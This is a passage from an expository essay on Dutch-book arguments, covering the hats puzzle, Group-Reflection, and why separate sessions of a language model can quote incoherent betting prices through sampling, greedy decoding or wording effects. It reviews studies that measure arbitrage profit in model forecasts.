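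(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

At that credence the bet is worth 3, and the bookie is offering only 2. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) give the same calculation in *The Puzzle of the Hats* and compare the situation to asking a friend to drive into town and bet on snow. If the friend's car tends not to start on cold mornings, he is more likely to place the bet when it would lose. Someone who thinks snow is 50% likely should not send him to bet at even odds.

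The figure of 3/4 depends on the other players volunteering too. If Alice expects them to stay back, the bookie will pick her whether or not the hats match, and her credence stays at 1/2. Selling for 2 is then fair, but she can't expect to profit from it. The calculation therefore shows that the players can't all volunteer at the price set by their credence of 1/2, because that price would be wrong if they all did. It doesn't prove that a rational player must always refuse.

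Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009), in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, treat the offer as a game to find out what the players should do. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. If each of the other players volunteers with probability p on seeing matching hats, a self-interested Alice who volunteers can expect to gain p(p − 3)/3, which is never positive. If she cares about the group's total, the expected value is 0 if she volunteers and p(2 − p) if she stays back. The table gives her expected gain for three values of p.

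| Chance that each other player volunteers on seeing matching hats | Self-interested, volunteers | Self-interested, stays back | Group-interested, volunteers | Group-interested, stays back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases she does better by not volunteering if there is any chance that the others will. In the only equilibrium where all three players follow the same strategy, nobody volunteers. The bookie is then left with the bet he sold in the dark, and he loses 1 if the hats differ.

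The reasons differ, though. A self-interested Alice worries that the bookie is more likely to pick her when the bet is bad, and the figure of 3/4 accounts for exactly that. A group-interested Alice doesn't mind who makes the sale. If everyone else who sees matching hats volunteers, her own offer affects whether the sale happens only if the hats differ, and then the group loses 2. She should therefore reason as if A were certain, which gives her an even stronger reason not to volunteer.

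The same reasoning applies to a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A vote of "innocent" changes the verdict only if all the other jurors have voted "guilty", in which case they probably had good evidence of guilt. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a juror who wants the right verdict may therefore have a reason to vote against her own evidence.

In their 2011 paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz also let the players volunteer when they see two different hats. If the players care about the group's interest, it is then a Nash equilibrium for everyone always to volunteer, because no player can prevent the sale on her own. This would complete the bookie's book, but the equilibrium is fragile. If there is even a slight chance that the other two will fail to volunteer, a player who knows that A is true can only harm the group by offering to sell. An arrangement in which nobody volunteers remains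 stable when players make occasional mistakes, and so does one in which only Alice volunteers, and only when she sees matching hats. The bookie can't rely on finding a seller in either arrangement.

The bookie might raise his offer. In *The Puzzle of the Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz let him pay 8/3 instead of 2, which would still guarantee him a profit of 1/3 if somebody always sold. At that price, a lone seller who sees matching hats expects to gain 2/3, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to refuse. The group's expected gain from this second bet, judged before the lights go on, depends on how the players respond.

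| What players do on seeing matching hats | Group's expected gain |
|---|---|
| All volunteer | −0.33 |
| Each volunteers with probability 0.29 | +0.14 |
| Only one designated player volunteers | +0.33 |

If the players can't agree on a plan beforehand, group-interested players should each volunteer with a probability of about 0.29. The bookie then finds a seller 65% of the time when the hats all match, which is when he loses on the second bet, but only 29% of the time when they differ. Self-interested players volunteer more often, with a probability of about 0.63 at this price, and their competition eliminates the expected gain.

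The bookie succeeds only against players who ignore one another and sell whenever the price looks good. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that betting prices can differ from credences when the chance of getting a bet depends on whether it will win. A related dispute concerns Sleeping Beauty, who may wake once or twice and cannot remember an earlier waking. In *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, Draper and Pust (2008) reject one attempt to separate her betting prices from her credences.

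### Group-Reflection

The hats puzzle also bears on whether members of a group should defer to one another's future opinions. *Group-Reflection* extends van Fraassen's principle from one person to several. It requires each member's credence in X, given that some member will later have a credence of k or less in X, to be k or less.

While the players in the puzzle are still in the dark, they all know that somebody will soon have a credence of 1/2 in A, so Group-Reflection would require all three to lower their credence to 1/2 or less immediately. That would be wrong, because the chance of A is 3/4.

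Bovens and Rabinowicz adapt van Fraassen's strategy to groups that violate the principle. The early bets are the same, but the bookie then tries to buy from any member whose credence has fallen far enough. For the hats, Skyrms's formula with a stake of 4 gives a profit of 4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1, as in the table. The strategy works if only one member could sell, as in a couple where the bookie can buy only from the wife. If several members might be willing to sell, each has to consider what the others will do, and the bookie may no longer be guaranteed a profit.

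They propose a restricted principle instead. A member should defer to another only if she thinks the other is rational, started from the same credences, has all her own present evidence, and will have all the evidence the other trustworthy members have by then. No player in the hats puzzle meets this standard, because none sees her own hat.

How we describe the person may also matter. Mahtani has argued that we shouldn't defer to a trusted person under a description that they wouldn't apply to themselves. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, replies that there are simpler ways to protect Reflection. But the hats case fits Mahtani's suggestion rather well. Suppose everyone who sees matching hats volunteers, and we describe one of them as "the player the bookie picks". Before he picks, the player doesn't know that the description applies to her, and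 her credence is 1/2. Once she knows, it is 3/4, the same as everyone's credence in the dark.

Christensen used the couple to argue that a sure loss doesn't establish a principle like Reflection. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that no Dutch book proves that the principle its victim broke is correct. A bookie could exploit someone whose credence in "Q or not-Q" is 0.95, but this wouldn't show that the right credence is 0.9. They still think a Dutch book shows that something is epistemically wrong, and they suggest that in the couple's case it is a failure to defer or a lack of trust. The explanation is more innocent for isolated instances, because an instance can't defer to a price it has never received.

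### Three instances with two reviews each

The hats example can be restated with documents. Suppose an operator has three independent reviews of a proposal, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Instance 1 receives the second and third reviews, instance 2 the first and third, and instance 3 the first and second. Let A now be the claim that the reviews are split. A fourth instance, which like Diana has no reviews, prices A at 0.75. At least one of the other three always receives two agreeing reviews, and any instance that does prices A at 0.50.

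If the instances know the whole arrangement, including how the bookie chooses a seller, they are in the same position as the players. The operator could also state in every instance's context that only instance 1 may sell. Having one designated seller was the group's best response to the higher offer.

If an instance doesn't know that the others exist, the bookie's offer looks like a fair bet, or a favourable one if he pays 8/3. The instance has no reason to treat being picked as evidence about A. If all the instances are in this position and sell at their fair prices, the bookie sells a bet to the fourth instance for 3, buys one back for 2, and takes 1 from the operator's account for certain.

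Together the instances are sure to lose, but each one's price is correct given its evidence. Unlike a player who ignores the others, they aren't being careless, because nobody has told them there are others. None of them knows how many instances there are or how the bookie will choose between them, but he does. His profit gives the operator a reason to change the arrangement, which the shared-purse reply already allowed for.

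An instance may know about the others but not how the bookie will choose. The right price then depends on how he chooses. The table is for an instance that has read two agreeing reviews and counts only its own bets. It assumes that every such instance would accept an offer of 2.

| Bookie's procedure | Chance of trading if the reviews are split | Chance of trading if they all agree | Credence in A given a trade | Sure profit for the bookie? |
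|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one willing instance at random | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | yes |
| Asks in random order and stops at the first acceptance | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | yes |
| Chooses one instance beforehand and asks only that one | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | no |
| Buys from every willing instance | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | no |

In the last two rows, a trade gives the instance no evidence about A, but the bookie has no Dutch book. If he asks only one instance, that instance may have read two conflicting reviews and refuse to trade. If he buys from everyone willing, he buys three bets when the reviews all agree and loses 3 overall. In the first two rows, the feature that guarantees him exactly one purchase also makes the trade evidence for A.

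If an instance thinks the first and last procedures are equally likely, its chance of trading when the reviews all agree is 2/3. Its credence in A given a trade should then be (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so it should ask for at least 2.40 for the bet.

### Comparing contexts and repricing

The first check is to compare the instances' full contexts, including any documents the software has retrieved. If one context contains everything in the other and more, it makes sense to defer to the price based on the fuller context, provided nothing else is wrong with that price. If each context has something the other lacks, as in the shipment case, this comparison gives no reason to defer to either price.

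We should also check whether the bookie could have planned his trades using only the prices and what every instance had been told. A bookie who knew only the two shipment prices could still have bought at 67p and sold at 75p, but he would have had no reason to buy from both instances, because the profit from doing so depends on having read the documents.

A table of completed trades doesn't show how the bookie found his sellers. The record also has to include the offers that instances refused, the order of all his offers, and the rule he used to choose a seller when several instances accepted. It should also include what he told each instance about the others. A sale at 0.50 by an instance that knew it was one of several candidates is more questionable than the same sale by an instance that thought it was alone.

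The most direct check is to reprice on the pooled evidence. The investigator puts all the relevant documents into one context, opens a fresh session with it for each original instance, and asks for a price without mentioning the earlier ones. Documents that appeared in both original contexts should go in only once, or an instance might count them twice. In the shipment case, both new prices should be near 0.86. With all three reviews, every instance should price A at 1 or at 0, because the reviews settle whether A is true.

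If the new prices agree, the difference in evidence probably explains the original gap. Either original price may still have been wrong for its own evidence, because a shared document might settle the question so firmly that it hides an earlier mistake. The operator also shouldn't necessarily pool the documents in practice, because one customer's files may have to stay out of another customer's session. The operator may then have to accept some exposure to bookies or limit which instances can trade.

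If the prices still differ when the instances have identical text, missing evidence can't be the whole explanation.

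## Finding out why instances of one model quote different prices

When two instances of one model read exactly the same text, the network computes the same next-token probabilities for both, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If one then quotes 0.60 for A and the other 0.45, the likely cause is the random draw that turns those probabilities into an answer. Incoherent prices can also arise because the system always picks the likeliest answer, or because a change in the wording of the question shifts the probabilities themselves. The cause affects both the remedy and whether the bookie has found one incoherent agent.

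### Random sampling

Suppose two instances' quotes for A are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Two random points on a line are on average a third of its length apart, so the expected gap is 0.10/3, or about 0.033. A bookie who buys at the lower quote and sells at the higher one earns that much on average on each pair of £1 bets, or about 0.017 per unit of total stake. With ten sessions, the expected gap between the highest and lowest quotes rises to 0.082.

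To collect this money, the bookie has to see both quotes before he trades. If he decides in advance to sell to instance 1 and buy from instance 2, he loses as often as he profits and makes nothing on average. If he must trade with instance 1 before he hears from instance 2, but knows that the midpoint is 0.50, he can sell to instance 1 when its quote is above 0.50 and buy from it when its quote is below. He then makes 0.025 on average, but loses money in the quarter of cases where the second quote is further from 0.50 on the same side. An operator could therefore protect itself quite well by letting each quote expire before the bookie can compare it with another.

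It is doubtful that a randomly drawn price expresses a credence. Mahtani imagines a bookie who reads the agent's credences from a spreadsheet. With random prices, the entry for A would change every time the bookie refreshed the page, although the agent had learned nothing. If a person set prices by spinning a wheel marked from 0.45 to 0.55, we would conclude at most that they found any price in that range acceptable.

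One way to avoid the effect of random sampling is to calculate a credence from the model's probabilities of saying yes or no, as *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) does. If the yes answers have a total probability of 0.45 and the no answers 0.30, with the rest going to evasive replies, the credence is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. This number is the same in two sessions with identical text, even if the two instances then give different answers.

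They leave phrases such as "I am quite sure" out of the count, to keep separate the question of whether a model's expressed confidence matches its credence. They suggest that a mismatch arguably breaks a separate coherence norm. If quotes of 0.60 and 0.45 both come from one underlying credence, at least one of them doesn't match it. The fault would then lie in the quotes rather than the credence, as in the earlier example with a stable internal credence of 0.52.

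Someone who treats each quote as the instance's real credence will say that two agents formed different opinions by chance, and that the book is interpersonal. On either view, the random gap does not show that one agent holds conflicting opinions about A.

### Picking the likeliest answer instead of averaging

Greedy selection removes the random variation, because the same text then always produces the same quote. But Goldstein shows that greedy selection can itself create a Dutch book from the prices of different bets. In his example, A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are.

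| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Goldstein presents the questions as a casino game. In the prompt, the model has a budget of $1,000 and must name the price at which it would be indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays $100 if a claim is true. The model prices each claim in a separate session. Its most likely answer for A is $30, with a probability of 0.4, and its most likely answer for B is $40. For "A or B", hypotheses 2 and 3 both give $30, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and is more likely than $70. The table shows the bookie's gains in dollars.

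| Instance | Bet | Price | Bookie's side | A true | B true | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 if A | 30 | sells | −70 | +30 | +30 |
| 2 | 100 if B | 40 | sells | +40 | −60 | +40 |
| 3 | 100 if A or B | 30 | buys | +70 | +70 | −30 |
| Total | | | | +40 | +40 | +40 |

The model loses $40 on total stakes of $300, or about 13.3 cents per dollar staked. The bookie needs no information that the instances lack.

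A person with the same uncertainty about the objective chances would take the weighted average rather than back the most likely hypothesis or pick one at random. For A this is 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21, and the same calculation gives 25 for B and 46 for "A or B". Since 21 + 25 = 46, the averaged prices allow no Dutch book. Goldstein also gives a parallel case for preferences, in which the most likely choices form a cycle and a bookie can take the model's money through a series of paid swaps, known as a money pump.

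The mechanism resembles a committee that votes separately on each figure. Suppose that four of its ten members accept hypothesis 1, three accept hypothesis 2 and three accept hypothesis 3. If the most popular figure wins each vote, the committee will publish 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". These figures don't add up, although each member's own figures do. Goldstein's general condition for this result is that the likeliest hypothesis has a weight below 0.5, while the other hypotheses disagree about A and about B but agree about "A or B".

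He adds that sampling makes a model even less coherent. This is true of most single sets of quotes: in his example, three independent draws fit together only about 17% of the time. But over many draws, the quotes average exactly 21, 25 and 46. A bookie who always sold A and B and bought "A or B" would therefore break even in the long run, whereas under greedy selection he would make $40 every time.

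Operators can also choose a middle option by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours more likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the system uses the network's probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. The table applies this to Goldstein's example, treating each price as a single token.

| Temperature | Average quote for A | Average quote for B | Average quote for A or B | Bookie's average gain |
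|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.00 | 25.00 | 46.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 22.06 | 26.76 | 42.31 | 6.5 |
| 0 (greedy) | 30.00 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 40 |

An operator who lowers the temperature to make quotes more repeatable may replace random errors, which average out, with an error that always favours the same side of the trade.

None of Goldstein's three instances has conflicting prices, so if each instance counts as a bettor, the Dutch book is interpersonal. The case for blaming the model is stronger here than with random sampling, because a single fixed rule produces all three prices and a bookie can predict them. Even so, the weights on the three hypotheses are coherent, and the inconsistency arises when the system turns those weights into answers one question at a time.

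### Whether Goldstein's argument applies to current models

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities are *semantically coherent*, meaning its answers about A, B and "A or B" reflect one underlying view of those claims. He also assumes that the model remains uncertain about which likelihood to state. He considers what would happen without each assumption.

Without semantic coherence, a model could first choose its answers for A and B and then put all its probability on the matching answer for "A or B". Its quotes would be coherent, but it would predict text less accurately, because people in the training text who accept A also tend to accept "A or B". Without the uncertainty, a model could work out the average internally and answer 21 every time. Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty. Text about likelihoods varies as much as text about anything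 else, so spreading the probability over several answers predicts it better. Developers also often penalize extreme predictions.

His reply about certainty is less convincing for models that companies have trained beyond next-word prediction. As Hofweber and colleagues explain, training on human ratings moves a model's probabilities away from those that best fit the text and towards those that earn a higher reward, which may partly reward truthfulness. Suppose the reward depends on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. With the weights in Goldstein's example, the best answer for A is the average, 21%, and answering 30% adds 0.09², or 0.0081, to the expected penalty. Such training would favour giving the average consistently, but a reward for sounding helpful would not.

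Models that reason before answering can also reach the average by writing out the possibilities and doing the arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues tested something similar with an invented problem about classifying proteins. The prompt stated the starting probabilities and how each experiment's results depended on the protein's type. In the simpler version, recent open-weight models came very close to the correct probabilities with reasoning switched on and did badly with it switched off. So some models can weigh hypotheses correctly when the prompt supplies the weights, but an ordinary forecasting question doesn't supply them, and two sessions may write down different possibilities.

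Filbry and colleagues cite Goldstein's argument and ran something close to a test of it on real forecasting questions. They found Dutch books across separate chats in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule, even though some of the models were reasoning models. When they asked the same questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

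This pattern fits Goldstein's claim that the trouble arises mainly between contexts, but it doesn't confirm his explanation, because random sampling and differences in wording could also have produced the violations. His title claims that language models can *never* be ideally rational. His argument doesn't support a claim that strong, since a model that reliably stated the average would avoid the Dutch book. Goldstein partly allows for this by saying that readers who reject his assumptions can still use the result to work out what a coherent model would have to do.

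### Dependence on wording

Goldstein's book uses the same form of question throughout. Dragonevskiy has a theorem about what happens when the form changes. Two authors have each written half of a hypothetical training corpus. Author 1 always asserts A, and author 2 always denies it. Author 1 writes in style 1 with probability (1 + r)/2 and otherwise in style 2, while author 2 does the same with the styles swapped. Here r measures how much the style reveals about the author, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

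A model that has learned this corpus perfectly will continue any text as its author probably would. By Bayes' rule, a text in style 1 comes from author 1 with probability (1 + r)/2, so that is the model's price for A when the question is in style 1. In style 2, its price is (1 − r)/2. The bookie sells A in style 1, buys it in style 2, and keeps £r on each pair of £1 bets, or r/2 per unit of total stake. If r is 0.2, the prices are 0.60 and 0.40, and he makes 0.10 per unit staked.

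The prices within each style are coherent, because the price of not-A is always 1 minus the price of A. Prices for the same claim differ only between styles. Next-word training does not remove this difference, because it scores each prediction in its own context and never compares two prices for one claim. More data or a larger network would only bring the model's prices closer to those in the theorem.

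Dragonevskiy describes the defect as a mismatch between imitating texts and answering questions, not as an error in Bayesian reasoning. In the corpus, style is evidence about the author, and a good reasoner uses it. But people using the model choose the language or format of a question freely, and their choice is not evidence about A. The model has to give a single price only across wordings that the operator has declared equivalent, and the training never identifies which ones those are.

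This is a good answer as long as the operator is right about which wordings are equivalent. Bets on "Will the shipment be late?" and "Will the shipment be late again?" pay out in the same circumstances, but the word "again" suggests that earlier shipments were late. Quoting a higher price for the second question would be a sensible use of that evidence, like the told instance's higher price in the earlier examples.

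The prices in the theorem are estimates of what an author would write, so it is also debatable whether they are credences in A. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text need not be coherent, because its task is to match a body of text that contradicts itself. They call such a model *arational*, like a toaster, rather than irrational. In their view, coherence norms do apply to models that developers have tuned for truthfulness, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

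When a tuned model gives contradictory answers, however, it is hard to tell whether it has violated those norms or faithfully learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating the two by training models from scratch on data with a known amount of contradiction. They report that in a similar companion study, the models' probabilities appeared to track the degree of contradiction in the data.

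A stable gap between wordings therefore counts against the idea that the model has a single opinion about A. The model in the theorem behaves like Christensen's husband and wife, where which of them replies depends on the style of the question. The bookie can reliably profit, which is a real problem for the operator, but the book is closer to an interpersonal one than to a synchronic book against one believer.

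### Dragonevskiy's experiments

Dragonevskiy measured prices from four small open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. He used different question formats to ask about invented facts and real ones, such as capitals and the heights of mountains. Random sampling cannot explain the price gaps he found, because he took the prices from token probabilities.

Before collecting the data, he decided that if the median profit from prices within one format was below 0.05 for every model, there was too little incoherence to study and he would abandon the project. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, which met that condition. He accepted the result for that measure, then looked for incoherence elsewhere in the data. The table gives the results of comparing a Russian yes/no format with an English true/false format.

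| Model | Mean profit per unit of total stake | Share of claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.151 means the two prices were about 0.30 apart on average. The gap doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger, since the 7B model did worse than the 3B model from the same family. The 7B model did badly mainly on a few subjects. Its median profit on books about negation and paraphrase was 0.000 for capitals, but 0.428 for mountain heights and 0.482 for river lengths. The maximum is 0.5, so its prices for heights and lengths typically contradicted each other almost completely.

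These results fit the theorem, but Dragonevskiy acknowledges that finding a match afterwards doesn't test a prediction. The two formats also differ in language and answer words, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. A third format, with numbered answers, gave prices that barely correlated with the others. He left it out of the comparison as unreliable.

He then tried to remove the gap by training. In the first attempt, with the 1.5B model, he added a penalty equal to the profit a bookie could make from negations or from changes of format. The average cross-format profit was 0.043, compared with 0.094 in runs without the penalty. But two of the four runs became coherent in a useless way, and their accuracy on a simple reasoning test fell to chance. A model can be perfectly coherent if it prices everything at 0.5, or if its prices are extreme and agree with one another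 but not with the facts.

In a second experiment, he also penalized the model for inaccurate prices on claims with known answers. Over ten runs, the average cross-format profit was 0.041, compared with 0.116 in the control runs, with no loss of accuracy on facts. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. When he kept the accuracy penalty but removed the bookie's profit, the cross-format profit was 0.137, no better than the control. This result is the most useful for explaining the gap because it suggests that learning the right answers isn't enough to make a model give the same price in both formats. The training has to compare the formats directly, as the theorem implies.

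The method transferred only partly to other models. It halved the cross-format profit in Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. In the 7B model, the profit fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the target he had set, and one of the four runs collapsed. A later trial with different settings avoided the collapse, but had only two runs for each setting.

Some of the apparent coherence may also be misleading, because the 7B model was almost certain of nearly everything, and a model can easily avoid small contradictions by pricing every claim near 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy adds that his training does not correct false beliefs that are consistent with each other, such as those of a consistent flat-earther. He registered his criteria as dated files in his own project folder, so no outside registry can confirm the dates. Nobody has yet shown that the results hold for much larger models or for questions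 in free text.

### Telling the causes apart

An investigator can separate the causes by asking for each price in several wordings and repeating each wording in many fresh sessions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a similar design for a different kind of question. It measures random variation by giving each model one prompt with ten random seeds, and sensitivity to wording by giving each model 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the study records its random variation as undefined instead of zero. Similarly, a bookie's records shouldn't count an instance's refusal to quote as agreement with other instances.

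| Check | Random sampling | Picking the likeliest answer | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one question in identical text | Quotes scatter | Every quote is the same | Average quote stays the same |
| Exchange the wordings between two sessions | Gap has no fixed direction | No gap if the wording has no effect | Gap follows the wording |
| Average many quotes for each wording | Gap shrinks towards zero | Misfit between related bets remains | Gap between wordings remains |
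| Price A, B and "A or B" in one wording | Misfits can average out | Misfit always has the same sign | Prices may fit together |

Averaging needs a reasonable number of sessions. If quotes were spread evenly over a range of 0.10 and sampling were the only cause of variation, the averages of 25 sessions for each of two wordings would usually differ by less than 0.01. A difference of 0.15 would be strong evidence that the wording matters. With only one session per wording, the investigator would count random variation as an effect of wording. Some studies allow for this, and *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its figure for the effect of prompts as an upper bound.

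Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random variation but introduces the likeliest-answer problem. If two prices have nearly equal probabilities, a trivial change of wording can reverse their order and make the quote jump, although the probabilities have hardly changed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation between repetitions and between prompts, which averaging reduces, from the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature, which averaging can't remove. Averaging a thousand sessions at temperature 0 would still give prices of 30, 40 and 30 for Goldstein's bets.

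The investigator should therefore use the token probabilities if the provider reveals them, and otherwise take many samples at a temperature of 1. Some providers don't let users set the temperature, as Andrews and Sarkar found with the GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested. Their repeated queries to GPT-OSS-120B, however, suggest that random sampling explains little of that model's incoherence.

How much each cause contributes can vary from task to task. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of models' answers, and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Betting prices could differ from both, so the investigator has to measure each cause's contribution for the model and kind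 of bet in question.

If the wording turns out to be the cause, one possible remedy is to average over several wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling across paraphrases made models' stated uncertainty better calibrated, meaning closer to how often they were right, without reducing their accuracy. But when Dragonevskiy adjusted the 1.5B model's raw prices to make paraphrases agree, without retraining it, accuracy on those claims fell by about three percentage points, from a level no better than guessing. A common price protects the operator from the bookie, but it may be further from the truth than one of the prices it replaced.

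## Measuring sure losses across separate sessions

Finding out how much a bookie could make from separate sessions of one model takes an experiment. Andrews and Sarkar's experiment comes closest to the bookie's position, because each price in its baseline test came from a session with no access to the others. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, about 95% of them from GPT-OSS-120B.

### Fourteen questions in fourteen sessions

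The forecasts concern 100 *stock-days*, each one stock on one date between August 15 and December 23, 2025. Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 dates at random and two stocks for each date. The prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and left out the company's name. GPT-OSS-120B came out on August 5, 2025, before any of these dates, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

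They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Every subset of these ranges is an event, which gives 2⁴ = 16 events. Excluding the impossible and certain events leaves 14, and the complement of each is also among the 14. Every prompt also told the model to act as a probabilistic forecaster.

GPT-OSS-120B answered the whole list five times. The researchers ran the linear program on each set of 14 prices and averaged the results. The mean arbitrage profit was 0.002067 per unit of total stake, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001471 to 0.002737. A bookie would make the same profit from two prices about 0.4p apart for the same £1 bet. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. All these figures are well above the limit for rounding to four decimal places.

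The other 14 models answered each question once. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, 0.1994, which is nearly a hundred times higher. This is equivalent to a 40p gap between two prices for the same £1 bet. On average, any coherent list would have to differ from Mistral's by about 0.20 on at least one event.

In each session behind these figures, the model quoted at most one price. If each instance counts as a bettor, even Mistral's large loss comes from a Dutch book against separate agents, none of which contradicted itself.

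### Coherence and accuracy

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their mean Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, where lower is better and a forecaster who always said 0.5 would score 0.25. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit, but only 32 differed clearly in Brier score. The rankings by profit and by Brier score were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order.

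Part of this correlation is mathematical. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of prices, some coherent set has a smaller total squared error whatever happens, and Dragonevskiy extends their theorem. For Mistral, the guaranteed improvement in the mean Brier score is at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003. That is a small part of the 0.019 difference between the best and worst scores, so most of the correlation probably has another cause, such as stronger models doing better at both tasks. Some of the models may also have learned about the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

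Prices from separate sessions can be incoherent even when each one is reliable. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* gives an example in which A is true half the time. The price of A is 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false, while the price of not-A in the other answer is always 0.50. Both are perfectly calibrated, since the events happen exactly as often as the prices imply. But the two prices add up to 0.5 or 1.5 rather than 1, so a bookie can make 0.25 per unit of total stake every time.

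The prices in the example add up to 1 on average. The paper proves that calibrated prices must be coherent on average, so an investigator with many cases can look for a mismatch that always goes in the same direction. Such a mismatch shows that the answers to at least one of the questions are miscalibrated, but it doesn't show which question is affected.

### Putting the questions in one context

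Andrews and Sarkar also gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query, in random order. The arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, and rounding could account for most of what was left. The model can evidently price all 14 questions consistently when they are in the same context, so the losses across separate sessions don't come from an inability to add up probabilities.

Two further tests split the 14 events into seven pairs and gave each pair its own session. The profit fell when each event was paired with its complement, but rose when the paired events had a weaker logical connection, such as two overlapping ranges. Both tests used the same number of sessions, so the reduction came from showing the model a question whose answer determined the answer to the other, not from sharing a context alone.

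We would expect this result whether each instance is a coherent agent and the model is not, or the model is a single careless believer. A person who answers related questions on different days may give figures that don't add up, then correct them when shown the full list, and we would still attribute the earlier figures to that person. The shared query shows that the mismatch is avoidable, which is useful to an operator.

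The query also made coherence fairly easy, because the model could see every question before answering any. It could choose four probabilities, one for each range, and add them to get the other ten. Asking the questions one at a time in a conversation is a harder test, because an early answer may commit the instance to something it would not have chosen if it had seen the full list. The single chats that Filbry and colleagues tested still produced some Dutch books.

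Two instances can also disagree even when each gives coherent prices. Suppose both receive the full list. Instance 1 prices a negative return at 0.48 and its complement at 0.52, while instance 2 prices them at 0.54 and 0.46. Each pair adds up to 1, but a bookie can buy the first bet from instance 1 at 0.48 and sell it to instance 2 at 0.54, making 0.03 per unit of total stake. Andrews and Sarkar computed the profit separately for each pass through the questions, so their measure would not detect this disagreement.

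### Repeated answers and irrelevant remarks

Averaging GPT-OSS-120B's answers over up to five passes reduced the profit only modestly. Averaging can't increase the profit, because the profit from averaged prices is never more than the average of the separate profits. The reduction was small because 95% of the answers were the same in every pass, so most of the mismatch is between answers to different questions.

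We would expect shared weights to produce identical answers to identical text, whether or not the model is a single believer with an opinion about the stock. This repeatability therefore doesn't show that the model is a single believer. Two separate people who follow the same manual will also give the same answers.

Irrelevant remarks, like the one about coffee, had a much larger effect, raising the profit about tenfold in the worst cases. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven notes. In the two most damaging, the person asking either admitted to knowing little about forecasting but having a gut feeling of around 70%, or said they were feeling optimistic. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% also raised the profit.

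In each of these tests, every session received the same note, so the profit didn't come from telling some instances more than others. A small shift towards the number in the note would be enough to produce it. If every price in a coherent set moved 5% of the way towards 0.70, the prices of the four single ranges would add up to 0.95 + 4 × 0.035 = 1.09 instead of 1. A bookie who sold all four bets would make 0.09 on a total stake of 4, or 0.0225 per unit, which is about eleven times the baseline. Andrews and Sarkar allow that someone's optimism might be evidence about a stock, but the model's prices should still be coherent after it has taken that optimism into account.

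Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Adding a count of how many past returns fell in each range reduced the profit, but telling the model to do the counting and start from the resulting proportions increased it substantially. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

These results make it harder to attribute the prices to a stable opinion in the weights, since a chance remark changes how consistent the prices are with one another. The results don't directly measure the gap between an instance that read a remark and one that didn't. To measure that, an investigator would have to combine prices from both kinds of session in one list.

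### What the profit leaves out

All these forecasts concern stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar ran the variations only on GPT-OSS-120B. They chose it partly because early tests suggested that it was unusually coherent, so using a single query may not make a model like Mistral Small 3.2 coherent. The figures also come from stated probabilities rather than trades.

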